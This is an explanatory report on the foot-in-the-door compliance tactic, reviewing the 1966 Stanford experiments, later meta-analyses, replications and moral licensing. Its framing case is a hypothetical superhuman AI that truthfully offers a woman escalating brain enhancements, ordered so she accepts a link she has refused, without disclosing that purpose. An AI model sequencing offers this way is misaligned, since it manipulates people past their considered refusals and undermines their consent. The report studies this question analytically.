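# Foot-in-the-door tactics and whether a sequence of honest offers can manipulate

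## The tactic and the question about honest offers

Foot-in-the-door is the tactic of making a small request first to raise the chance that someone will agree to a larger one later. The name comes from door-to-door salesmen, who would wedge a foot in the doorway so that the householder could not close the door. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, psychologists at Stanford University, published the first experiments on the tactic in 1966. Others have run many more since, with mixed results.

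A person can use foot-in-the-door without saying anything false. The small first request and the larger one that follows may both be genuine, and the person asked can refuse either. This makes the tactic a hard case for anyone who thinks of manipulation as a kind of lying. The case is harder still when the requests are chosen by a machine that predicts people better than people do. For example, a superhuman AI might offer someone a series of improvements to body and mind, describe each one truthfully, and put them in the order that makes the person most likely to accept the last. The question is whether the AI has then manipulated that person.

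In an everyday example of the tactic, a charity worker stops a passer-by and asks for a signature on a petition against landmines. Signing takes ten seconds and costs nothing. A week later the charity writes to the same person and asks for a monthly donation. The signature is the small initial request, and the donation is the larger target request, which the charity had in mind all along. The charity may have some use for the petition, but it collects the signatures to make donations more likely, and they can serve that purpose even if it throws them away.

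Two other tactics are easy to confuse with foot-in-the-door. In a low-ball, the requester gets agreement to a deal and then reveals a higher cost, as when a car dealer shakes hands on a price and then mentions that the tyres are extra. In door-in-the-face, the requester makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes the smaller request that was the real aim. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) put foot-in-the-door and the low-ball in one family, because both use an easy preparatory act to make people more likely to accept a demanding request. The two differ in honesty, though, because the car buyer agreed to incomplete terms, whereas the petition signer knew exactly what signing involved.

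### How researchers test it

A charity that tries the tactic and collects a lot of money can't tell whether the tactic helped, since the same people might have given just as much without the petition. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. One group receives the initial request and then the target request, while the control group receives only the same target request. The researchers then compare the groups' compliance rates, meaning the share of people asked who agree to the target request.

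*Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) describes a test close to the charity case. Researchers invited 1,008 men and women, picked at random from e-mail lists, to visit a website in aid of a humanitarian organisation. Some visitors came to a petition form before a request for a donation, while the control group went straight to the donation request. The petition raised compliance with the request for money. Web pages made both requests, so no fundraiser was present to show disappointment at a refusal.

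Suppose 100 people receive only the donation request and 30 of them give. Another 100 receive the petition first; 80 sign it, and 40 of the 100 later give. The compliance rates are 30% and 40%, so the petition appears to have added ten percentage points. The second rate includes the 20 people who did not sign, because excluding them would bias the comparison. Suppose instead that the petition had no effect, so that 30 people in the second group gave as well, all of them signers. A researcher who dropped the non-signers would divide 30 by 80, get 37.5%, and report a gain of 7.5 points. That gain would come entirely from removing the least agreeable people from only one group.

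Even if the petition did nothing, chance differences between the groups would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more, in either direction, about one time in seven with 100 people in each group, but almost never with 1,000. Small experiments on a modest effect will therefore disagree with one another, and a single success or failure is weak evidence.

Even a large and careful comparison leaves some questions open. The people who signed the petition also met the charity once more than the control group did, so familiarity with the charity could account for some of the difference. To separate the two effects, researchers need another group that has the contact without the small request. Because the result is a difference between groups, it also does not show which ten of the hundred donors would otherwise have kept their money, or what they were thinking when they decided to give.

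### Enhancement, refusal and the case of Ana

In ordinary speech, to enhance something is to improve it, but writers on the ethics of enhancement use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives a standard definition of enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what restoring or sustaining health requires. The definition used here is similar but also covers changes that aren't biomedical. An enhancement is a change to body or mind meant to raise abilities beyond health, rather than to treat illness.

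On either wording, whether something is an enhancement depends on its use. The same operation to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that developers of even the strangest enhancements will almost always be able to point to some medical use when they want to test and sell them. It also notes that each enhancement targets a particular capacity, such as memory or mood, rather than the whole person, and that improving one capacity may impair another.

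Brain implants are at the medical end of this range for now. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss. The first person to receive Neuralink's implant, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for about eight years when surgeons implanted it in January 2024, and it lets him move a cursor by thinking. Ashlee Vance's *LIFE* magazine feature, *The Merge*, sets Arbaugh's story beside a larger ambition that people in Silicon Valley call "the Merge", the point at which human and artificial intelligence become one. Investors have funded that ambition. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced the company's stake in a laboratory whose long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth,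 2024) treats implants for healthy people as a serious enough prospect to need their own ethics, with concerns including privacy, autonomy and inequality.

In this report, a superhuman AI is one that does better than any human at the narrow task of predicting what a particular person will agree to, and when, and choosing offers accordingly. A sequencer is whoever chooses the order, size and timing of a series of offers, such as a charity, a salesman or an AI.

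Suppose a woman called Ana has thought about where technology is going and has said that she will never let a machine take part in her thinking. This is an outright refusal, a considered statement that a person does not want a certain enhancement at all. Someone who says "not yet" or "not at that price" is instead telling the other party what a better offer would look like.

Over several years, an AI makes Ana five offers. The first is a headband that improves her sleep. The second is a drug that improves her memory. The third is a stimulator, worn on her head, that acts on her brain through the skull. The fourth is an implant, and the fifth is a permanent link to an AI that helps form her thoughts.

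Each offer is honest. The AI states its terms, risks and effects truthfully and fully, and Ana can refuse it without penalty. If she turns down the drug, she keeps the headband, and nobody sulks or raises the price. None of the offers is a low-ball, because no drawbacks emerge after she agrees. But the AI put the headband first and the link last because it expects each yes to make the next more likely, not for her convenience. It doesn't tell her this when it offers the headband.

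Ana's refusal plainly covers the link but not the headband, which does no thinking for her, or the drug, which is not a machine. It is less clear whether it covers the stimulator and the implant. Whether an implant takes part in her thinking depends on what it does, and she may not have had anything so specific in mind when she refused. So she could accept three or four of the offers without going back on her word, and by then she would be one step away from the link she ruled out.

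In the terms of the experiments, the headband is the initial request and the link is the target request, but the fit is loose. A donor to the landmine charity makes two decisions a week apart, and nobody asks beforehand what the donor thinks of monthly giving, whereas Ana makes five decisions over years and has already answered the last of them. Unlike signing a petition, some of what she accepts also acts on the brain she will use to judge the next offer.

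### What manipulation means

As a first definition, manipulation is influence that neither forces someone nor gives them good reasons. It would be force if the AI had Ana sedated and fitted the implant while she slept, and persuasion if it changed her mind by showing her sound evidence that the link would give her what she wants from life. The definition leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong, although in everyday speech the word is usually a criticism.

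It is also too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression without offering much of a reason, since one good suit is poor evidence of what a person is usually like. Few people would call that manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what separates the suit from the guilt trip. Some point to a failure to engage the person's reason, others to trickery, and others to pressure. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, judges that manipulation is pervasive in people's lives and still not well understood. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes it as a means of getting people to do what they were not at first inclined to do, and says that distinguishing it from other forms of power, such as persuasion and coercion, is both important and difficult. Ana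 was not inclined to accept the link, but the same is true of anyone won over by a good argument to something they had opposed.

Even without a settled definition of manipulation, the honesty of each offer is not enough to clear the AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its discussion with ten tactics that an imaginary man, Irving, might use on a woman, Tonya, after his reasons have failed to move her. The list includes exaggeration, but also continual nagging, which need not involve saying anything untrue. The way a speaker arranges true statements can matter as well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, though both figures state the same fact. Philosophers have reached no consensus on whether a surgeon who picks the first figure on purpose is manipulating the patient.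 The surgeon's position is similar to the AI's, since both tell the truth, have to start somewhere, and choose their starting point for its effect on the answer.

The verdict matters because it may affect whether Ana's consent is valid. Most medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent, though they agree far less about which influences are manipulative. An implant needs surgery, and surgery on a healthy woman needs her valid consent. If the order of the offers manipulated Ana, her signature may not give the surgeon permission to operate, even if the consent form is accurate.

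The first question is whether this ordering works, meaning that fewer people like Ana would accept the link if the AI offered it on the first day, with nothing before it. The second is whether the ordering, if it works, is manipulation. Experiments can test the first question directly, but they help answer the second only when they reveal something about how the tactic works, because a compliance rate does not show why people accepted. Ana might accept the link because three earlier devices and drugs have given her good evidence that the AI describes risks accurately, or because she finds it awkward to say no after saying yes three times. Either reason would raise the compliance rate, and a simple comparison of two groups could not distinguish between them.

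## The first experiments, 1966

In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked how someone can, without pressing people harder, get them to do something they would rather not do. Salesmen and the people behind wartime indoctrination had long believed in starting with something small.

### The cupboard study

In the first study, a man telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, chosen at random from the directory. He said he was from the California Consumers' Group. The target request was to let five or six men from the group's staff spend two hours in the woman's home, free to go through her cupboards, listing and classifying all her household products. Four groups of 36 women heard this request, and the groups differed in what the same man had said to them by telephone three days earlier.

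| Group | The call three days earlier | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | He asked her to answer some questions about household soaps and, if she agreed, asked them | 19 of 36 (52.8%) |
| Agreement only | He made the same request, but told women who agreed that he was just lining people up and would call if he needed them | 12 of 36 (33.3%) |
| Introduction | He described the organisation and its survey and asked for nothing | 10 of 36 (27.8%) |
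| Control | No call | 8 of 36 (22.2%) |

A woman who answers the soap questions has agreed to a request, carried it out, and become familiar with the caller's voice. The agreement-only and introduction groups help to separate the effects of these steps. If familiarity alone explained the increase in compliance, the introduction would have raised it about as much as the survey did, but it produced only two more acceptances than no earlier call. Agreeing to the survey without taking it produced another two, and most of the rise appeared only among women who had the chance to answer the questions.

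Chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between the survey group and the control group less than one time in fifty. It would produce the gap between the survey group and the introduction group about one time in twenty, and the gap between the survey group and the group that only agreed to the survey about one time in seven. So the study gives fairly good evidence that the survey call raised compliance, but only weak evidence that carrying out the small task matters more than agreeing to it.

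The introduction was also an imperfect match for the survey. Hearing about the consumer group taught a woman that it existed, but answering its questions also showed her that the caller would ask about soap, thank her and hang up. In *Techniques of Social Influence*, Dolinski (2016) remarks that trust would seem crucial when the request is to let strangers into the house. Part of the gap could come from women reasonably learning that the caller was harmless. Ana would learn something similar about the AI from a headband that worked as described.

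### The lawn sign study

In the second study, Freedman and Fraser no longer had the same person make both contacts. Interviewers went door to door in Palo Alto, and two weeks later a different interviewer, apparently unconnected with the first, made the target request, which was to put a very large sign reading "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn for seven to ten days. The sign was badly lettered, and a photograph showed it hiding much of the front of a house. The final analysis covers 105 women and seven men.

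The initial request took four forms. The researchers asked some residents to display a sign three inches square and others to sign a petition to California's US senators. Each sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. The initial request could therefore match the lawn sign request in issue, type of task, both or neither.

| Initial request | Same issue as the lawn sign | Same kind of task | Agreed to the lawn sign |
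|---|---|---|---|
| Small safe-driving sign | Yes | Yes | 19 of 25 (76.0%) |
| Safe-driving petition | Yes | No | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | No | Yes | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Petition to keep California beautiful | No | No | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |
| None (control group) | – | – | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |

The 47.4% surprised Freedman and Fraser more than the famous 76% did. A request to sign a petition about the beauty of California nearly tripled the share of residents who accepted a road-safety sign. Greater concern for road safety might explain the effect of a road-safety petition, and greater comfort with displaying signs might explain the effect of a small window sign, but neither explains this result. Obligation to the visitor doesn't explain it either, since a stranger made the second request. Whatever carried over from one visit to the next could not depend on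 the issue, the task or the person being the same.

The other rows are odd too. If interest in the issue and ease with the task each raised compliance, a request that matched on only one should have done better than a request that matched on neither. But the three figures are almost identical, and compliance is higher only when both match.

These groups are too small to conclude much from the exact pattern. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between nine acceptances out of 19 and four out of 24 about one time in twenty. The overall result is much firmer. Across all four forms of the initial request, 49 of 88 residents (55.7%) agreed to the lawn sign, and chance would produce so large a difference from the control group less than one time in 500.

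### Faults in the design

The caller in the cupboard study knew which group each woman belonged to. He could have unintentionally sounded warmer or waited longer for an answer when he called back a woman who had already helped him. The lawn sign study avoided this problem because the second interviewer did not know what each resident had heard two weeks earlier.

Freedman and Fraser also added the introduction group after they had finished with the other three. They therefore did not assign women to it at random, and the caller had more practice by the time he reached them. This weakens the one comparison meant to rule out familiarity as an explanation.

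The researchers began with 156 women and analysed 144, because they could not reach the other 12 for the second call. Only the groups that received two calls could lose women this way, and this may have inflated their compliance rates, since a woman who is hard to reach may also be too busy for visitors. But the loss is too small to explain the result. If four of the missing women came from the survey group and all four would have refused the visit, the group's compliance rate would fall from 52.8% to 47.5%, still more than double the control group's.

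In the lawn sign study, the interviewers made the same initial request to everyone they approached on a given block, because neighbours who compared notes might have become suspicious. But neighbours also tend to have similar incomes and lawns, and they live with the same traffic. If drivers regularly sped down one street, all the residents there with strong views about careful driving would be in the same group. The odds given above treat each resident as an independent case, so they make the lawn sign results look somewhat firmer than they are.

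Small groups can differ by chance even when their members don't live on the same streets. *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (Foss and Dempsey, 1979) describes a group of students who were first asked to display a poster and later gave blood more often than the control group. This looked like a foot-in-the-door effect until the researchers noticed that 47% of the poster group had given blood before, compared with 37% of the control group. Previous donors are much more likely to give again.

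Both 1966 studies also counted a spoken yes as compliance. The researchers never carried out the cupboard searches or put up the signs. A yes on the telephone is easy to take back, and some of the women might have done so when a date was set or a husband came home. Foss and Dempsey could check whether people did what they had agreed to do, because the Red Cross kept a list of the students who came to its donation centre. In their first experiment, only about half of those who had agreed to give blood turned up. The rate was 82% among experienced donors and 21% among newcomers. Few people in Palo Alto can have had a billboard on the lawn before, so they may have been more like the newcomers. A spoken yes still measures something, and the control groups' answers were just as easy to give, but we cannot tell from these studies how many extra signs the tactic would have put up.

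Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that no later study has found an effect as large as the one from 1966.

### The women who refused the survey

Freedman and Fraser made the target request both to people who had agreed to the initial request and to people who had refused it, and counted both groups in the results. Retellings tend to leave this out. Dolinski, for example, writes that the vast majority of the women answered the soap questions, and does not mention that the caller also rang back those who refused. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close rereading of the paper, quotes it as reporting that only about two thirds of the women agreed to answer the questions. None of those who refused later agreed to the visit.

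About two thirds of the 36 women in the survey group, or 24, answered the soap questions. The other 12 or so refused both the questions and the later visit, so all 19 women who accepted the visit came from the 24 who took the survey. Their compliance rate was therefore about 79%, well above the published 52.8% for the whole group.

The 57-point gap between this 79% and the control group's 22.2% is not a fair measure of the gain, because only the 79% leaves out the women who refused the survey. The control group also includes women who would have refused it if the caller had offered it, and nobody can identify them. Dropping the refusers from one group only is the same mistake as dropping the people who would not sign the landmine petition.

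A fairer estimate compares the survey-takers with similar women in the control group. If about 12 of the 36 control women would have refused both the survey and the visit, the eight who accepted came from the other 24. The comparison is then 79% with 33%, a gain of 46 points. The same answer comes from dividing the gap between the full groups by the share who took the survey:

(52.8 − 22.2) ÷ ⅔ ≈ 46

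This calculation assumes that refusing the survey did not change a woman's answer about the visit. But some women who would have let the men in if the caller had asked for the visit first may have found it easier to say no after refusing him once. In that case, the first call lowered compliance among the refusers and raised it by more than 46 points among the survey-takers.

Comparing the full groups, 52.8% with 22.2%, needs no such assumption. It is also the comparison that matters to a sequencer deciding whether to start small, who cannot know in advance who will refuse the initial request and so has to count the people put off by that request.

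Nobody can make the same estimate for the lawn sign study, because Freedman and Fraser don't report what share of residents agreed to each of the four initial requests, only that the shares were roughly equal. Macmillan Learning could find no basis in the paper for some later accounts in which nearly everyone agreed. Strictly speaking, then, the study measures the effect of hearing a small request, whether or not the person agrees to it.

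### Explanations and the authors' warning

Freedman and Fraser considered several ways the tactic might work. Someone who has done a favour may feel involved with the person who asked for it and find it harder to turn that person down. This fits the cupboard study, where the same man made both calls, but does not easily explain the lawn sign study, where a stranger made the second request. The small request might also get people involved in an issue or a kind of activity, but the petition about California's beauty worked even though the lawn sign involved a different issue and a different kind of activity.

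They therefore suggested a broader change, in which a person who agrees to a small request may come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing", someone who helps strangers and acts for good causes. The petition and the lawn sign both asked residents to do something for the public good. Dolinski (2009) notes in *People in a freezer* that this explanation came a year before the psychologist Daryl Bem set out self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes from what they have done.

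The suggestion was a guess made to fit the results. Freedman and Fraser had not asked anyone in either study how they saw themselves, and they acknowledged that they could not tell from their data which explanation was right. They still thought involvement was plausible, and more than one process may have contributed.

They also warned against applying the results too widely. All the requests appeared to come from non-profit organisations, and the lawn sign study deliberately used uncontroversial issues, since almost everyone in Palo Alto could be expected to favour safe driving and a beautiful California. People objected to the sign's size and ugliness, not to its message. Selling a product or a dogma is different, because the buyer or listener may not want what is on offer, and the authors left open whether the tactic would work there. The experiments did not test a case like Ana's, because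 she objects to the link itself and not to the trouble of having it fitted.

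## How large the effect is, and when it fails or reverses

Researchers have since used the tactic to raise money for causes such as a city zoo and the fight against cancer. In an experiment that Dolinski describes, Patricia Pliner and colleagues gave residents of a small town a sticker about caring for people with cancer and asked them to wear it. Nobody refused, and when collectors came the next day, those who had taken stickers gave more generously than others. Joseph Schwarzwald and colleagues used a method even closer to the landmine charity's. They asked people to sign a petition to fund a social club for disabled people, waited two weeks, and then asked for money. Nearly everyone signed, and those asked to sign were more likely to give than those who weren't.

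At least six meta-analyses of foot-in-the-door, each combining many experiments into one estimate, were published between 1983 and 2024. All of them found that a small initial request raises compliance on average, but by much less than the 1966 results would suggest. In some of the experiments, the small request made people less likely to comply.

### The average effect

Across the experiments pooled by Burger (1999) in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, 41.5% of people who had received a small request first agreed to the target request, compared with 28.3% of people in the control groups. A fundraiser who got the same results would gain about 13 extra donors for every 100 people approached. If the small request never puts off anyone who would have agreed without it, it persuades fewer than one in five of the people who would otherwise have refused.

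Burger's paper reports an odds ratio of 1.47, but that number is a ratio of agreement rates, 41.5% after a small request divided by 28.3% in the control groups. Odds are the number of people who agreed divided by the number who refused. They were about 0.71 (41.5/58.5) after a small request and 0.39 (28.3/71.7) in the control groups, so the true odds ratio is about 1.8. Readers who compare the printed 1.47 with true odds ratios from other reviews will underestimate the effect Burger found.

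The pooled percentages treat all participants as though they had taken part in one experiment, so a study with groups of very different sizes can distort the total. Burger's pool contains such a study, by Allen, Schewe and Wijk.

A hypothetical example shows how pooling experiments can distort the effect. Suppose that across several experiments, 300 of 1,000 people in the control groups agree to the target request, compared with 400 of 1,000 people who receive a small request first. The gap is ten percentage points. Now add an experiment with 100 people in the control group and 1,000 in the other group, and an easier target request that 60% of people agree to with or without a small request first. The pooled rates become 32.7% and 50%, and the gap grows to 17 points, even though the tactic had no effect in the added experiment. If the added experiment instead had a harder target request that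 only 10% of each group agreed to, the pooled rates would be 28.2% and 25%, and the tactic would appear to reduce agreement.

A reviewer can avoid this problem by comparing the two groups within each experiment and then averaging the results. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, using 37 results from experiments on requests to help others or support a good cause. They estimated the average difference between the groups at 0.44 standard deviations (Hedges' g), slightly larger than the typical effect in social psychology.

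In an older paper, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found a correlation of .17 between receiving the initial request and agreeing to the target request, which they called small. The correlation would be 0 if the initial request made no difference, and 1 if everyone who received it agreed to the target request and nobody else did. They found .17 under the best conditions they could identify, so it is closer to a ceiling than an average.

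The three results look more alike on the same scale. The table shows what each would mean for a target request that 28.3% of people accept when they hear it alone. The conversions in the first and last rows are approximate.

| Review | What it reported | Compliance after a small request |
|---|---|---|
| Dillard and colleagues | r = .17, under the best conditions | About 45% |
| Burger | 41.5%, against 28.3% in control groups | 41.5% |
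| Ferguson and colleagues | g = 0.44, for prosocial requests | About 47% (margin of error 40% to 54%) |

The other three reviews, by Beaman and colleagues in 1983, Fern and colleagues in 1986, and Pascual and Guéguen in 2005, also found that agreement to a small request tends to carry over to a larger one.

The typical gain is between 13 and 19 percentage points, compared with about 31 in the cupboard study and 39 in the lawn sign study. But the effect varies so much that the average is a fairly poor guide to what will happen in any one setting. Ferguson and colleagues estimate that, after accounting for chance, the effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, the small request lowers compliance in about one setting in ten. For a target request that 28.3% of people would accept on its own, compliance would fall between about 20% and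 75% in 95% of settings.

### Missing studies

All these averages may be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Ferguson and colleagues looked for unpublished work and found a good deal on related topics, but none on foot-in-the-door. The tactic has been around since the 1960s, and they point out that old unreported studies are hard to trace.

Most of the published experiments were also small, and half of the 37 results came from studies with 74 people or fewer. Even if a small request really does raise compliance from 28.3% to 47%, an experiment with 37 people in each group would produce a statistically significant difference less than 40% of the time. A complete record of such experiments should therefore contain many nonsignificant results.

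Ferguson and colleagues ran three checks for missing results. They first plotted the results by effect size and precision, and found both significant and insignificant ones, with no obvious gap where failed studies would appear.

They then tested whether less precise studies reported larger effects, as one would expect if small studies were published only when they found large effects. They found no such relationship, but the test was weak because its margin of error includes a bias large enough to account for nearly all of the average effect in a study of typical size.

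The last check was a model that estimates how likely statistically insignificant results are to be missing. The model fitted the data better when it allowed for missing studies, which suggests that some are missing. But correcting for them raised the estimated effect slightly, from 0.44 to 0.47. Ferguson and colleagues still cannot rule out an overestimate, and they advise other researchers to treat their averages as upper limits.

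Reviews can also repeat errors about individual studies. Ferguson and colleagues cite Foss and Dempsey's work on blood donation as evidence that the tactic works, even though the poster group had a higher share of previous donors.

### Repeating the 1966 experiment

A direct replication avoids some of these problems because it repeats one procedure instead of averaging many. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski describe repeating Freedman and Fraser's original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. They found that the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. Compliance also fell over the decade.

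They explain the results by the procedure's "high ecological validity", meaning its closeness to everyday life. People may be learning from experience, so that someone who has heard a sales pitch after each of several innocent questions starts to wonder what the next question is for. Ukrainians may have had less of this experience than Poles in 2003 and caught up by 2013. If so, the tactic works best on people who don't recognise it, and it should weaken wherever salespeople use it heavily.

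However, an experiment can give a statistically insignificant result even when the effect still exists. If the tactic raised compliance by the 13 points in Burger's review, an experiment with 36 people in each group, as in the cupboard study, would miss the effect about three times in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 200 people in each group. We would expect one success and three failures if the tactic had stopped working in most places, but small experiments could easily produce the same results if the effect were modest and unchanged.

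The wider literature shows little sign of a decline. In the prosocial experiments that Ferguson and colleagues reviewed, published between 1972 and 2018, later studies did not find smaller effects than earlier ones. Door-in-the-face has also held up in a direct replication. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes how researchers made the same requests that Robert Cialdini and colleagues had used 45 years earlier to 410 people on a campus in Cologne, and got almost the same pattern of answers. So people have not become immune to tactics that use two requests, although a replication with German students is limited evidence about Polish and Ukrainian adults.

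### Asking again too soon

The tactic can make people less likely to agree to the larger request. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made a small request and, once people had agreed to it, a larger one. The larger request came either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone new.

| Who made the target request | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
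| Same person | At once | 7% |
| Same person | Two days later | 62.5% |
| New person | At once | 51% |
| New person | Two days later | 50% |
| Control group | – | 27% |

Three of the four versions roughly doubled compliance. The other cut it to about a quarter of the control group's rate, even though the people who got that version had just shown they were willing to help.

One explanation is reciprocity, the norm that people should return favours and take turns in giving. Someone who has just done a favour is owed one, so they can refuse an immediate second request from the same person without feeling rude. A new requester owes them nothing yet, so they don't have this reason to refuse.

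Reciprocity can also explain why timing matters differently in foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face. In door-in-the-face, the requester gives way first by dropping the large request, and the other person feels they should give something in return. Dillard and colleagues found that this tactic works only when the second request follows quickly, presumably because that feeling soon fades. In foot-in-the-door, the requester owes the favor, so a quick second request comes when that obligation is freshest.

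But reciprocity does not easily explain why 62.5% agreed when the same person came back after two days, still having done nothing in return. At most, reciprocity predicts that the reluctance would wear off and leave people about as willing as the control group, but they were more than twice as willing. Something else must have raised compliance, and making the second request immediately must have more than cancelled that effect.

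Another explanation is reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom to choose seems under pressure. A person who hears a large request straight after agreeing to a small one may realise that the small one was bait, and refuse to take back control. After two days the connection is less obvious, and when a stranger asks, there may seem to be no connection at all. The compliance rates fit reciprocity and reactance about equally well, and both could have contributed.

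The tactic sometimes works within a single conversation. Peter Reingen asked students on campus for donations to a heart disease charity, and Dolinski reports that he did much better when he first asked them a few survey questions about the charity. People also differ in how they respond. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, found that students with a strong preference for consistency overcame their resistance to a quick second request when the researchers drew attention to the students' earlier helpfulness.

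Chartrand and colleagues found that the delay between requests mattered only when the same person made both. When a new person made the second request, 51% agreed if asked immediately and 50% if asked later. Several meta-analyses seem to contradict Chartrand and colleagues. Dillard and colleagues found that delay made no difference to foot-in-the-door. According to Dolinski, other reviews agree about delay, and Fern and colleagues found that the tactic works whether one person or two people make the requests. The conflict may come from looking at timing and requester separately. A review that sorts experiments by delay alone combines same-requester and new-requester experiments, and if a new person made most of the quick second requests in the literature, delay would appear not to matter.

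In Ana's case the same AI makes all five offers, which is the arrangement most likely to backfire if the offers come too quickly. An AI that predicted her answers well would leave time between offers. Ana might welcome the gap, since she could use the headband for a few months and find out whether it works, but the gap would also make the sequence harder to notice.

### Payment and other people's answers

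Payment can also cancel the effect. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues telephoned people to ask them to join a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later a different researcher asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Dolinski reports that 64.3% of the unpaid group agreed to the interview, compared with 45% of a control group that had not received the first request and only 33.3% of the group that had been offered money. Dillard and colleagues likewise found that the tactic's success across experiments depended on whether the first request came with an incentive.

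This result could matter a good deal for enhancement because a useful device rewards the person who accepts it. Ana takes the headband to sleep better, and she does. If that benefit works like the $1.50, her first yes may do little to make her accept the memory drug. But the money gave people a reason to take part that had nothing to do with pedestrian safety, whereas better sleep is the whole point of the headband. The telephone experiment cannot show whether a benefit of this kind has the same effect as a payment.

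People may also learn from a first request what others do. Burger lists conformity among the processes that can raise or lower compliance, and judges that the evidence supports a role for each of them. If someone collecting signatures mentions that nearly everyone on the street has signed, people may hear the next request believing that their neighbours usually help. If the collector complains that hardly anyone has signed, they learn that refusing is normal, and the small request can make them less likely to agree to the next one.

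This effect doesn't require a sequence. A charity could skip the petition and quote the same figure when it asks for the donation. But a sequence produces new figures at every step. Suppose 90% of people who use the headband go on to accept the drug. The AI could truthfully tell Ana this when it offers her the drug, but the figure would exclude everyone who turned down the headband. If only 10% of people offered the headband had accepted it, those who went on to accept the drug would be 9% of everyone offered the headband.

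### Moral licensing

Separate research on moral licensing seems to predict that a good deed will make people less helpful afterwards. On this theory, people who have recently behaved well feel free to do something bad or skip something good. Someone who has signed a petition might feel that they have done their bit and decline to donate.

In the best-known experiments, published by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, people who had been given a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision. Findings of this kind have replicated poorly. A large replication at many sites found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in the original. Other teams failed to reproduce three more prominent findings, and in one of those cases people who remembered a good deed gave more to charity rather than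 less.

Ferguson and colleagues found reliable licensing only in experiments that gave people a chance to do something bad, such as cheating. Even in those experiments, the average effect was 0.25, and it fell to around zero after correction for missing studies. When the second act was a good one, the first good deed made almost no difference, excluding foot-in-the-door studies.

More recent work suggests that licensing depends on being watched. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with more than 21,000 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect size was 0.51 when someone observed the participants and −0.01 when nobody did. The evidence favoured an effect among observed people, and no effect among unobserved people, by roughly nine to one in each case. On this evidence, people who license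 themselves are thinking of their reputation as well as their conscience.

Most people who receive a foot-in-the-door request answer it in front of the person asking, so they should be especially prone to licensing, yet on average they become more helpful. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, though they acknowledge that this is speculation. In foot-in-the-door experiments, researchers ask for help twice, and the second request is larger, whereas licensing experiments often pair a good deed with an unrelated temptation.

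The way researchers label their work may also contribute. Ferguson and colleagues counted a study as foot-in-the-door if its authors described it that way. Before 2001, researchers who found that a small favour made people less helpful had a failed foot-in-the-door experiment, and may not have published it. After 2001, they could publish the same result as moral licensing. Either way, it would be missing from the foot-in-the-door average, making the tactic look more reliable than it is.

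The two predictions conflict most directly over token support for a cause. Ferguson and colleagues describe research by Kristofferson and colleagues in which people who had shown their support publicly were less helpful later, while those who had shown it privately were more helpful. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022) examines the same question for blood donation, where the small act is wearing a ribbon. It notes that some studies of blood donation found more help after a small act but others did not.

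Licensing is a greater worry for a charity than for the AI in Ana's case. Wearing a headband to sleep is not a good deed, so it doesn't make her feel morally entitled to refuse the next offer.

### Favours and benefits

Nearly all of this evidence concerns favours, in which the person asked gives up time, money or lawn space for someone else's benefit. Burger left out requests that would benefit the person asked. Ferguson and colleagues left out requests with no moral content, such as those to take part in market research. These exclusions made the experiments in each review easier to compare, but neither average applies to the offer of a useful product as a result.

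There is some evidence that the tactic is less effective when the request doesn't serve a good cause. Dillard and colleagues concluded that it works only with a prosocial topic. Reingen and Kernan (1979) tried it with a commercial request for information and found no significant difference from the control group. However, Dolinski reports that Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig raised the share of people willing to answer telephone survey questions about income or pornography by more than ten percentage points by asking milder personal questions first. Answering a survey is not much like giving to charity, but it is still a favor to someone else. Researchers have also tried the tactic in cancer prevention, where the person who agrees is the one who stands to benefit, but such requests make up a small part of the literature.

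Signing a petition is a favour to the charity, whereas an enhancement offer is a favour to the person being asked. If the AI gives Ana a headband that cures her bad nights, she may feel that she owes it something. Reciprocity would then push her towards accepting the next offer, even if it came quickly, and the fall to 7% that Chartrand and colleagues observed would be a poor guide to what she would do. If she paid full price for the headband, she might feel that neither side owed the other anything.

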